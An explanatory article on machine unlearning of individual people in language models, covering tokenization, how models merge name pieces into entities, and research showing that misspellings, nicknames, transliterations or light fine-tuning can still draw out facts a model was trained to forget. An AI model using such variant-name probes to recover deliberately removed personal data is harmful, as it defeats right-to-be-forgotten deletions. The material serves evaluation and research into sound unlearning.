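# Misspellings, nicknames and tokenization variants of a person's name after unlearning

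## What are the variants of a name, and what is unlearning?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer produces or holds chosen knowledge. A developer might do this after someone invokes the European right to be forgotten, or after a publisher finds its books in the model's output. Often the chosen knowledge is everything about one person. The developer then usually trains and tests the unlearning on one standard spelling of that person's name, called the canonical name. But a person may go by several names, and other people can misspell any of them.

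In *RWKU*, a benchmark for unlearning famous people, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied six methods to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with the investor "Warren Buffett" as the target. They then had the model fill in the missing year in a sentence about the birth of "Warren Edward Buffett". Under four of the methods, the model still produced the right year, 1930, though under one of these it gave the birthday to "Warren G. Harding", the "Oracle of Omaha". Under one of the other two methods, it produced 1920.

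This example doesn't show that the middle name is why the model still gave the year. Jin and colleagues don't print a result for the same sentence with plain "Warren Buffett", so the model might also have given the year under that name. The unlearning data may also have included his full name. The team trained on short biographies that the model had written about each target, and one of the samples they print, for the novelist Stephen King, also calls him "Stephen Edwin King". A fair test would change only the name and compare the results.

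### From letters to tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each with a number, so the model receives numbers rather than letters. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about four characters.

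Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding or something close to it. The method starts from single characters (or bytes), finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges the pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the merges in the same order. Frequent words therefore stay whole while rare ones are split into pieces, which may not match the word's grammatical parts. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness" split into "un", "h" and "appiness".

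A space before a name also changes how it is tokenized. Willison (2023), in *Understanding GPT tokenizers*, looked up "David" in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found entry 3271 with a space in front and entry 11006 without. The Hugging Face documentation for that tokenizer warns that it treats a space as part of the token, so it encodes a word differently at the start of a sentence. The two numbers don't indicate that the entries are the same name, so any connection between them has to come from training. The same vocabulary also has an entry for " davidjl", probably the username of someone who posted more than 163,000 times in a Reddit forum devoted to counting. A name gets its own token by appearing often in the text used to build the tokenizer, and fame helps only if it makes the name appear more often there.

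Capitals have a less predictable effect. In *What do tokens know about their characters* (2022), " PlayStation" with a leading space is one token, "PlayStation" without it is two, and " PLAYSTATION" is three. The effect also differs between tokenizers. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026), Llama 3 keeps "Running" whole but splits "RUNNING" into "RUN" and "NING". Mistral splits "RUNNING" into three tokens, and Gemma 2 keeps it as one.

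The table below shows how a tokenizer might split a surname such as Buffett. These splits are invented for illustration, and a real tokenizer may well split the name differently.

| Form of the name | Possible tokens (illustration only) |
|---|---|
| " Buffett", in mid-sentence | one token, with the space inside it |
| "Buffett", at the start of a line | Buff · ett |
| "buffett" | b · uff · ett |
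| "Buffet", misspelled | one token, the same one that stands for a meal |
| "बफेट", in Devanagari | five or more tokens, some smaller than a letter |

Measurements support the last row, though not for Buffett's name. *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Pravin and colleagues, 2026) uses 601 pairs of names for the same people, each written in both Latin letters and Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. Tokenizers split the Devanagari forms into about three times as many tokens as the Latin forms. For the Qwen2.5 model, the Devanagari names averaged 16.5 tokens.

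### Four kinds of variant

A name can vary from its canonical form in four ways, which differ in who would produce them and how much of the original they keep.

**The same string with different tokens.** *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) defines a tokenization of a string as any sequence of vocabulary entries that join to form the string. The tokenizer picks one, called the canonical tokenization. The number of alternative tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text. In the paper's example, one version keeps "John Doe" as a single unit, while another has "of Jo" followed by "hn Doe". Someone typing into a chat window will not normally produce the second version, because the tokenizer converts their text to the canonical one, but someone running a downloaded model can feed it token numbers directly. A leading space is a borderline case because it changes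 the string but not the visible name, and ordinary writing regularly produces names both with and without it.

**Small spelling changes** are typos, changes in capitalization, and added or dropped accents. Wikipedia has many of them among its redirects, which are alternative titles that lead to the right article. For example, "Nicolas Sarközy" leads to "Nicolas Sarkozy". *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses these redirects for a question set. A small spelling change leaves most of the letters the same but may change the tokens.

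**Some variants use different words for the same person**, such as nicknames, stage names, birth names and initials. Stevie Wonder's birth name, "Stevland Hardaway Judkins", looks almost nothing like his stage name. *Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) replaces "Prince Charles" with "Charles Philip Arthur George". A model is unlikely to work out such a link from spelling, so it must have been trained on text that connects the names. Some variants are harder to classify, such as "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo, which looks like a typo but replaces one real first name with another.

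**Other scripts.** A transliteration roughly preserves a name's sound but replaces all its characters. Converting it back by machine rarely restores the canonical name. Gopal and colleagues tried five automatic schemes for turning Devanagari into Latin letters. The schemes shortened the average name to between 7.7 and 10.4 tokens in Qwen, but they produced the customary Latin spelling for only 0.8 to 4.5% of names, so most of the output was new misspellings.

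Published tests sometimes mix names with other ways of referring to a person. Jin and colleagues include an attack that replaces key terms with synonyms, "such as aliases for people", but their printed example for Stephen King is a description, the mastermind behind *The Stand*. A score that combines aliases with descriptions is hard to interpret as a result about names.

### What happens inside the model

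Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position, and passes the whole row of vectors through a stack of layers, often thirty or more. Each layer has two working parts. Attention copies information into a position from the positions before it. The feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each position separately, and much research treats it as the place where the model looks up stored facts. Both parts add their result to the vector already there, which Baser and colleagues write as

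hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the vector after layer l, and aₗ and mₗ are the contributions of attention and the MLP in that layer.

A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model first has all of "Warren Buffett" available at the name's last token. There, early layers combine the name's tokens into an entity representation, a process called detokenization, and later layers retrieve facts about the person from that representation.

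### What unlearning is supposed to achieve

The surest way to make a model forget some text is to retrain it from scratch without that text. Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *OPT-OUT*, call this exact unlearning and rule it out for large models because of its cost. All other methods approximate it by adjusting the finished model. They usually use two sets of text: the forget set, which the developer trains the model to forget, and the retain set, which represents what the model should keep. For each of their 20 target people, Choi and colleagues built the retain set partly from question-and-answer pairs about ten neighbours, people whose Wikipedia pages and the target's link to each other.

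Researchers disagree about how far forgetting should extend beyond the forget set. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different goals. Untraining undoes the influence of the examples in the forget set. Unlearning, in their stricter sense, also removes the wider concept that those examples represent.

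The distinction between untraining and unlearning affects what counts as a failure for names. Suppose the forget set holds a hundred pages that say "Warren Buffett", while other pages that say "Warren Edward Buffett" remain in the training data. A model retrained without the hundred pages would still learn his year of birth from the rest. Giving the correct year under his full name is therefore acceptable for untraining but a leak for unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues classify privacy deletions as untraining, which suits a customer's own records better than it suits a celebrity whom thousands of people have written about. Work on removing a whole person, which Choi and colleagues call entity-level unlearning, needs the wider goal of unlearning, so it matters if a nickname still draws out facts about that person.

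Forget sets are often built in a way that makes them narrow. In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) had the model write questions about the target and kept only those that contained the target's name. This filter keeps the questions on topic, but it also makes it likely that unlearning uses only one form of the name.

The main methods differ in what they push against:

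- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training and raises the model's error on the forget set. By itself it tends to wreck the model: in the experiments of Choi and colleagues, a Llama 3.1 model fell from 68.1 to 33.9 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set, and with such a retain term the score was 60.7.
- Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the answers in the forget set as examples of what not to output, and measures their probability against that in the original model. The pressure eases as an answer becomes unlikely, which slows the collapse.
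- RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the vectors inside the model. It pushes those that arise from forget-set text towards a random direction at a chosen layer, and holds those from retain-set text close to where they were.
- Locate-then-edit methods look for the MLP layers that supply a fact at the last token of the name, and rewrite weights only there. ROME changes one layer for one fact, while MEMIT spreads thousands of changes over several layers. Both come from knowledge editing, which replaces one stored answer with another, and they serve for unlearning when the new answer is a refusal.

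### Hiding an answer and removing the knowledge

A model that replies "I don't know" may have lost the fact, or it may still hold the fact but no longer output it in reply to that question. Researchers call the second case suppression. Another wording, such as a misspelling of the person's name, may bring out a suppressed fact, which would show that the model never lost it. If the misspelling fails, that is only weak evidence that the fact is gone, because the model may not have recognised the person.

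Training a model to refuse gives the clearest evidence of suppression. Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3 this way and measured how much of the correct answer appeared in its output. The score fell from 76.4 to 13.4 on direct questions, but only from 85.9 to 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. The refusal training had used questions, and its effect barely carried over to the other format.

Ma and colleagues found a similar gap with invented authors, whose biographies they had first taught to a Llama 2 model. After they trained the model to prefer refusals, its answers' overlap with the right ones dropped from 0.98 to 0.01. But its accuracy at ranking a paraphrase of the right answer above altered, false versions fell only from 0.655 to 0.515. Gradient ascent on the same material lowered that accuracy to 0.225, so a much larger drop was possible.

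Wang and colleagues also report that models tend to keep the target facts in their middle layers after unlearning, even where the final output has changed. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), researchers took a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books and trained it a little more on text with the strings "Ron" and "Hermione" deleted but "Weasley" and "Granger" left in. When asked about Harry's friends, the model produced both full names. The extra text did not contain the first names, so the model must have retained them after unlearning. This was a qualitative check on two very famous characters.

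## How does a model turn the pieces of a name into one person?

GPT-2's tokenizer splits the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". None of these pieces means much alone, but a model that has learned about him can complete "Pietro Mennea is a citizen of" with "Italy". Research since 2022 suggests that this happens roughly as follows. In the early layers, attention copies information from the first three pieces to the position of "nea". The MLP at that position combines this information with the vector for "nea". Further MLPs add facts about the sprinter, such as his sport and country, producing the entity representation. Later, attention picks out the country and moves it to the last word of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

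The evidence for these steps comes from separate experiments on different models, and much of the best evidence concerns ordinary English words, not names.

### Where the merging happens

The term "detokenization" dates from 2022. Researchers at Anthropic had found neurons in early layers that respond to the last token of a long word or of a famous person's name, as Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues recount in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024).

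In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose that all such models work in four stages. The first is detokenization, which joins tokens into words. In the second, the model builds up features of the person or thing, and in the last two it turns these into a prediction. The researchers deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95% of their accuracy after most of these changes, but removing the first layer ruined the output. Early layers also attended more to the previous five tokens than later layers did, as expected if early layers are joining tokens into words.

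This evidence is indirect, because deleting a layer shows that the model needs it but not what the layer does. Lad and colleagues themselves treat the first layer as an extension of the token vectors and place the merging just after it. They also warn that the stages overlap and describe average behavior across many kinds of token.

Part of the process is visible in a model's weights. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, took apart the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2 without running the model at all. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head scores how much the current token should draw on each earlier one. One term of that score depends mainly on which two tokens are involved:

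T = (eᵢ W eⱼᵀ) / (σᵢ σⱼ)

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the vectors of the current and the earlier token, W is the head's learned matrix, and the two σ are scaling factors. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token as " Jackson" and computed T for all 50,257 vocabulary entries. In head 7, the highest-scoring tokens were " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael", followed by "Michael" and "Peter" without the leading space. So this head links the surname to both tokenizations of a first name.

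Over the whole vocabulary, the head's scores tended to be high for token pairs that are common in web text, with an AUROC of 0.88 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Other terms of the score favour nearby tokens. If the link depends on how often two tokens occur together, a misspelled first name should get a weaker link, though Kamoda and colleagues did not test misspellings. Their analysis also doesn't explain how the model avoids merging neighbouring tokens that don't belong together.

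### What attention and the MLP each contribute

The most detailed experiments are in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* by Busigin and Pinter (2026). To judge whether a model has merged some pieces correctly, one needs to know what the correct result looks like. Busigin and Pinter therefore used English words that normally form a single token and forced the model to take them in two pieces, such as "ta" and "ble" for "table". If the merging works, the vector at "ble" should end up like the one the model computes for the whole token. They call the similarity canonicity:

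canonicity = cos(h_split, h_whole)

where both vectors come from the second-to-last layer, and 1 means that they point in the same direction.

The main model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the experiment used 8,933 words. Canonicity varied a lot depending on where a word was split. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" did almost no harm. After "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word, "draft" or "diet". The model's top prediction for the next token matched the one for the whole word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth.

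Busigin and Pinter then paired splits that merge well with splits that merge badly. For example, "po·or" merges well into "poor" (canonicity 0.91), while "err·or" merges badly into "error" (0.48). Both splits end in "or", so the difference must reach the last position through attention. To test this, they used activation patching. They copied the output of one component from the good run into the bad one, let the model finish, and measured how far the final vector moved towards the good word. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero) closed 53% of the gap, compared with 8% when the output came from an unrelated word.

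In another set of pairs, the first piece was the same, as in "fo·lder" (0.94) and "fo·od" (0.51). Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, because attention brought nearly the same information from "fo" in both runs. Copying the output of the layer-1 MLP closed 53%. So attention brings information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there.

Three heads account for most of attention's contribution, and the vectors they write point only very slightly towards the vector of the whole word (average cosine 0.053), so attention doesn't supply the finished word. The MLP's contribution is gradual. When Busigin and Pinter removed the layer-1 MLP output at the last piece, average canonicity fell from 0.95 to 0.78, and it rose smoothly as they scaled the output back up. They take this as evidence against a dictionary-like lookup, in which an entry either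 matches or doesn't. If names work the same way, a slightly wrong spelling might produce a partly right vector. This is a guess, because the experiment varied the strength of the MLP output and not the spelling.

Models take more layers to combine words that are split into more pieces. The last position held most of the necessary information (80% of the gap closed) by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six. The middle pieces relay information from the first one. Going from two pieces to three added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one. Some name variants, such as the Devanagari names that Gopal and colleagues measured, are far longer than anything in this test.

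The same two steps appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter examined, from eight families. The number of layers they took depended on how the model represents token order. Models with rotary encoding, which Llama uses to represent the distance between tokens, needed one to five layers for two-piece words. Models that learn a separate vector for each position, such as GPT-2, needed five to ten. The newest of the twelve is Gemma 2, from 2024, and the largest has 7.1 billion parameters, so applying the result to the leading models of 2026 is an extrapolation.

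### Misspelled words and longer names

In their earlier study, Kaplan and colleagues also split single-token words, and they tested misspellings too. They fed Llama 2 each word after 100 tokens of its original context, then checked at every layer whether the vector at the last piece was closer to the original word than to any other entry in the vocabulary. At the best layer, this was true for more than 80% of the split words. It was true for only about 40% of the misspelled words, which they made by swapping two neighbouring letters or by deleting or inserting one. A third of the misspelled words didn't match the correct word at any layer.

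The misspelling result is more relevant to name variants than the split result, because it compares two different strings. In this test, the vector for a misspelled word sometimes matched the correct word, but often did not. A match means only that the correct word was the nearest entry, so the two vectors may still differ.

Kaplan and colleagues tested ordinary words that, like many surnames, have no token of their own and always take several. They took the vector at a word's last token, inserted it into a prompt to repeat a word, and checked whether the model could spell the word out. The model succeeded for 64% of the words with vectors from layers 5 to 7. It failed for 22.6% with vectors from every layer, which may mean that it never forms a single vector for those words.

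Kaplan and colleagues also tested how merging affects the recall of facts, by asking a model for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. The model answered 88% correctly, compared with 95% when the names were intact. When they cancelled the MLP outputs that carried the country's name, in about 5% of the layers, the score fell to 41%. Cancelling the same number of random MLP outputs lowered it only to 74%. So, at least for countries, when the model cannot put a name together, it also loses access to much of what it has stored under that name.

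Feucht and colleagues studied the names of people and works in Llama 2 and Llama 3. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify a token and the tokens just before it from the vector at that token's position. The probes worked reasonably well on most text in the early layers. But at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", their accuracy dropped sharply within a few layers, while there was no such drop at "Star". Long words produced the same pattern. Feucht and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model overwrites information about the individual pieces as it forms a vector for the whole name.

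That would help the model treat name variants as the same person, since later layers could hardly tell spellings apart if no trace of them remained. But a simple probe can miss information that the model still uses. Feucht and colleagues restricted their main test to prompts that the model answered correctly, and they leave open what happens with people who are not famous.

### From the name to a fact

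Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the standard account of the later steps in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

The researchers converted the vector at the last token of a name into scores over the vocabulary and examined the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For the American football player Joe Montana, these included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". They then measured the share of the 50 that also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words. This share came close to half in the upper layers. It was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the plain average of the name's input vectors, so the model adds most of these associations during processing. In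 GPT-2, the share fell by about 88% when the researchers cancelled the output of the early MLPs, and by less than 30% when they cancelled attention output.

To see how the model extracts the answer, they next blocked the final position of the prompt from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers. The probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt also lowered it, but at earlier layers. The final position apparently takes in what is being asked before it draws on the name.

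The entity representation holds many facts, and the one needed is rarely prominent in it. When an attention layer's top token was the answer, that answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the entity representation. Attention therefore selects the needed fact from the representation. This also depends on earlier layers having processed the name. When Geva and colleagues replaced the name's vectors with less processed versions from early layers, the rate of successful extraction fell by up to half.

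This account fits some other models better than others. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar process in Gemma 2, where early attention heads merge a name into its last token and later heads extract the facts from there. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that Qwen-based models concentrate factual associations more in attention than in the MLPs. Work on GPT-style models may therefore overstate the role of MLPs in other models.

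### How a model marks a name as known

A name can also fail at a different point. Ferrando and colleagues found that models carry a signal for whether they can recall anything about a name, again at its last token. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a vector down into a small number of active features out of a list of many thousands. To find the features they wanted, they tested Gemma 2 on basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each feature they calculated

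s = f_known − f_unknown

where the two f are the shares of known and unknown names on which the feature is active. A few features scored high for all four types of name, and others did the same for unknown names. The separation peaked around layer 9 of 26 in the smaller Gemma model.

In one of their examples, "Michael Jordan" activates the main feature for known names, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates the one for unknown names. One extra letter can therefore be enough to change which feature activates, though a single example doesn't show how often this happens.

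The features also affect what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of the "unknown" feature to the vector at the end of the name, the smaller Gemma model refused nearly every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. Adding the "known" feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" feature also made the later heads that fetch facts attend less to the name. The effects on refusal were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

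*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a related mechanism. It reports that the model refuses by default and that features for known names suppress the refusal. The method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in a companion paper, replaces the model's MLPs with more interpretable components that only approximate them.

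Both studies point to the same danger with misspelled names. If a misspelling doesn't activate the "known" features, the model may refuse to answer or draw less on the name, even though every fact about the person is still in its weights.

### Why merging one spelling does not unite two

The detailed mechanism is still unproven for names that always take several tokens. Busigin and Pinter could only study words that have a single-token form, because they needed that form for comparison. They mention proper names among the cases they had to leave out and call it an open question whether the same two steps apply to them.

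Models may not combine the words of a full name in the same way as the pieces of a split word. As a check, Busigin and Pinter repeated their attention test on ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the model has nothing to merge. Copying the attention output closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. "Warren Buffett" resembles both cases, since it is two separate words but refers to one person. The work of Feucht, Geva and Ferrando suggests that models gather such names at the last token, but it doesn't establish that this happens in the same layer, or that the same components play the same roles, as for "ta·ble".

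Even if the mechanism were the same, that would not settle how a model handles name variants. The experiments on split words show that the model's vector at the last token of "ta·ble" is often close to its vector for "table", but both inputs spell the same string. A name variant is usually a different string, so the question is whether the vectors for "Warren Edward Buffett" and "Warren Buffett" are also close. A model could merge the tokens of each name perfectly and still give the two names different vectors. For example, Feucht and colleagues note that Llama 2 splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. Finding that the model had merged each form would not show that the two resulting vectors were alike.

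A misspelled name may share at least some of its pieces with the correct spelling, but for a pair like "Stevie Wonder" and "Stevland Hardaway Judkins", merging the pieces of one name cannot produce the other.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested directly whether different names for the same thing end up close together. They ran about 160,000 English sentences through five models, among them GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and took the vector at the last token of each name. Then they measured how well the vectors for one person, place or organisation formed a cluster apart from all the others. To describe how different the names were, they used edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one string into the other:

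D = the average, over all pairs of names, of edit distance ÷ length of the longer name

For "Buffett" and "Buffet", D would be 1/7, or about 0.14.

Overall the clusters were fairly good, with scores between 0.66 and 0.8 out of 1. In Llama 2 the score rose from 0.3 at the input to 0.81 at layer 8, so the early layers bring different names together. But all five models did notably worse when D was above 0.8, as with the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as "Taugrés". Llama 2 scored 0.5 for names this different.

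These figures probably overstate how well the models handle bare names. Before measuring, Sakata and colleagues reduced each vector to 20 dimensions chosen to best separate the labelled entities. Vectors that cluster well in those dimensions can still differ greatly in others. The team also gave the model each sentence twice and took the vector from the second reading, so the surrounding text could help identify who or what the name meant. A short question such as "When was Stevland Hardaway Judkins born?" provides much less context.

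The team also tested whether names that cluster poorly lead to different answers. Llama 2 completed sentences about when organisations were founded and where they are based, using 20 organisations whose various names are similar to each other and 20 whose names are very different. On average, an organisation's most common answer made up 71% of the answers across its names in the first group and 39% in the second. The samples are small and contain no people, and the percentages measure agreement, not accuracy.

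Agreement would not prove that two names share a vector either, because the model may have learned the same fact separately from texts that used each name.

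## Before any unlearning, do variant names reach the same facts?

A test of name variants needs a baseline from the model before unlearning. Suppose a model has unlearned a singer but still correctly answers 30 of 100 questions that use her birth name. If it answered 35 correctly before, unlearning had little effect on those questions. If it answered 90, it has lost two thirds of those answers. And if a model could never answer questions that used the birth name, its wrong answers after unlearning are no evidence of forgetting.

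The baseline for exact names is now very high. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested three recent models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. They recognised nearly all the public figures, and more than 97% of their answers about gender and age were correct. When asked whether they recognised made-up control names, Gemini and GPT also gave positive answers for 14 to 20% of them, so a positive answer is weak evidence by itself. Most of the evidence on variants comes from smaller and older models.

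### Changing only the name

The most direct test is RedirectQA, the question set that Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues built for *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. It changes only the name in each question, so the right answer stays the same. The facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and the variants come from Wikipedia's redirects. Wikipedia's editors often label a redirect with the reason for it, such as "from birth names" or "from misspellings". The team chose 33 of these labels by hand because some redirects are not alternative names. For example, a book's title may redirect to the article on its author. They also dropped any variant that matched the name of another Wikidata entry.

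This left 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of a canonical name and a variant. Of these pairs, 8,667 involve alternative names and abbreviations, 4,928 spelling variants and 2,884 typical errors, with some pairs in more than one group. The subjects include organisations such as The New York Times, and the published results do not separate them from people.

Nishida and colleagues put the questions to 13 models, ranging from a Pythia model with 410 million parameters to an OLMo 2 model with 32 billion, and including Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. Before each question, they gave the model fifteen worked examples about other kinds of fact. They called a pair consistent if the model got both questions right or both wrong.

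For example, the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, gave David Guetta's occupation as "DJ" but answered "actor" for his pseudonym, "Jack Back". It correctly identified Stan Coveleski as a baseball player but answered "actor" for "Stan Covaleski", a common misspelling. Removing the full stops from "J. M. Coetzee" did not change its answer.

All 13 models were inconsistent on some pairs. Spelling variants, which differ in features such as accents, punctuation or capitals, gave the most consistent results. Typical errors generally came next, and alternative names and abbreviations were the least consistent. Initials were especially hard. Long names gave better results, possibly because they often contain words from the canonical name, as "Warren Edward Buffett" does. Pelé's full name, "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", shares no words with "Pelé", and Nishida and colleagues use it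 to show how a model might know a fact under one name and miss it under another. Larger models were often more consistent than smaller ones of the same family, but not always. The pattern was similar when the team reworded the questions.

Consistency across all pairs is not quite the right measure for unlearning, since it also counts pairs in which the model knew nothing under either name. What matters is how often the variant works when the canonical name does. Nishida and colleagues chart this for each of the 13 models and each type of variant, and they give the raw counts for a pilot study with the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The pilot used an older question set, PopQA, to which the team had added redirects in a similar way:

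| | Canonical name: right | Canonical name: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Variant: right** | 4,285 | 608 |
| **Variant: wrong** | 2,821 | 6,775 |

In this model, before any unlearning, the two names led to different outcomes in 23.7% of the 14,489 pairs. But of the 7,106 pairs in which the canonical name worked, the variant also worked in only 60%. If, after unlearning, variants leaked half of the facts originally available under the canonical name, that would be almost the maximum.

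In the remaining 608 cases, the model answered correctly only when asked with the variant. For example, it said that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly said that "Pepillo II", the same man, played soccer. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, since soccer is a likely answer for any Spanish-sounding name. Others are probably correct because the training text mentions the person more often by nickname. Unlearning research can easily miss such facts if developers first test the model with canonical names and drop the questions it answers incorrectly.

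### How often the model has seen the name

The training text of the Pythia, OpenSciRef and OLMo 2 models is public, so Nishida and colleagues could check whether common names work better. They used a program that matches names in text to Wikipedia articles. For each question, they counted how often the training text mentions the person under any name and how often it uses the particular name in the question.

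The particular name's count and the person's total count tend to rise together, which makes it hard to say which of them matters. The team therefore used partial correlations. To find what the total count adds, this method removes from both the total and the model's accuracy whatever the particular name's count can predict, then measures the correlation between the remainders. Swapping the two counts shows what the particular name's count adds.

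For variant names in the largest Pythia model, accuracy had a partial correlation of 0.146 with the person's total count and 0.064 with the count for the particular name. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the particular name's count had the stronger correlation, at 0.114 compared with 0.065 for the total. For canonical names, the person's total count helped predict accuracy in all ten models the team could analyse, while the name's own count added little or nothing in most models.

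For variants, both the count for the particular name and the person's total across all names usually mattered. Only the name's own count should matter if a model stored separate facts under each name, and only the total should matter if all names led equally well to one shared set, so neither account fits. But the correlations are small, and one of 0.146 corresponds to about 2% of the variation in accuracy. The matching program also misses some mentions, and errors in the count for a particular name could make the person's total seem more important than it is. The analysis had to leave out every name the program never found, which removed about 86% of the data for Pythia.

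Even if the result holds, it is consistent with two explanations. The model may store several partial copies of the facts, each tied to some of the names, or it may store one copy that it retrieves less reliably when given a rare name.

### Asking the model whether two names match

Nishida and colleagues also asked the largest Pythia model directly whether two names belong together, with questions such as whether "NYT" is an initialism for The New York Times. For each true pair they added two false ones, one with a random character changed and one with a different but similar entity.

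The model accepted 33% of the true pairs and rejected 71% of the false ones. The average, 0.522, is barely above the 0.5 that guessing would give. It accepted only 21% of the typical errors, even though models answer factual questions more accurately with those errors than with aliases. The test's design may partly explain these results, because it counts a name with one wrong character as a false match, although many readers would take it for a typo.

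Gopal and colleagues asked a similar question, but only about people. They paired canonical names with aliases, birth names, pseudonyms or nicknames. When both names were in Latin letters and the question was in English, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model accepted 56.3% of the true pairs and rejected 99.6% of the false ones.

This model is heavily biased towards answering "no", so its answers understate how well its scores separate true pairs from false ones. On Marathi questions with both names in Devanagari, its average accuracy on true and false pairs was 0.525. When the researchers added a single constant to its score for "yes", the average rose to 0.879.

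Some of that separation may come from spelling alone. A simple classifier that compared only the two strings reached 0.933 on the same test people. But when Gopal and colleagues chose false pairs with more similar names, the string classifier dropped to 0.796, while a classifier that read the model's internal vectors reached 0.908. So the vectors seem to contain information beyond spelling. Asking a model whether it knows that two names match is therefore a poor way to predict which variants will elicit facts.

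### How models cope with typos

Language models generally perform worse when evaluated on misspelled text, according to the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025). The drop in performance can be small if the rest of the text makes the intended word clear.

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, "cygnet". They kept only the definitions that a model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word, turning "young" into "youneg", for example. With one typo, the Gemma 2 models still got 86% right at 2 billion parameters, 93% at 9 billion and 95% at 27 billion.

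The researchers wanted to know which parts of the model respond to the typo. A typo also changes the number of tokens, so they needed a control for that. They used the correctly spelled word and forced the model to take it in as many pieces as the misspelled one, for example "y" and "oung". For each neuron, a single unit inside an MLP, they calculated

Δ = s_typo − max(s_clean, s_split)

where each s is the neuron's average activation on one version of the text. A high Δ means that the neuron responds to the misspelling more than to either the normal word or the split one. They called the top 0.5% "typo neurons".

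Gemma 2 had many of these neurons in its early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in their late layers. All the models also had many in the middle layers, where a model draws more on the wider context. In Gemma 2, the neurons in the early part of the middle layers were more active when the model answered correctly despite the typo.

Switching off the typo neurons in the smallest Gemma model lowered accuracy on misspelled text from 86% to 73%, while switching off random neurons had no such effect. But accuracy on clean text also fell, from 100% to 84%, so the name "typo neurons" is slightly misleading, because these neurons also help the model process clean text. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a neuron that repairs a typo from one that the typo disrupts.

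They looked for "typo heads" in the same way, by comparing how widely each attention head spreads its attention over text with and without typos. The heads that changed most spread their attention more widely when there was a typo, which suggests that they gather information from the context. The evidence that models need these heads to handle typos is weaker. In the 9-billion-parameter model, switching them off lowered accuracy on misspelled text to 81%, but switching off random heads lowered it to 76%.

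Tsuji and colleagues did not test names, and a short question about a person is probably harder. The other words in "a youneg swan" leave few possibilities for the misspelled word, but in "When was Waren Buffett born?" little besides the surname helps the model correct the first name. A typo can also turn one person's name into another's.

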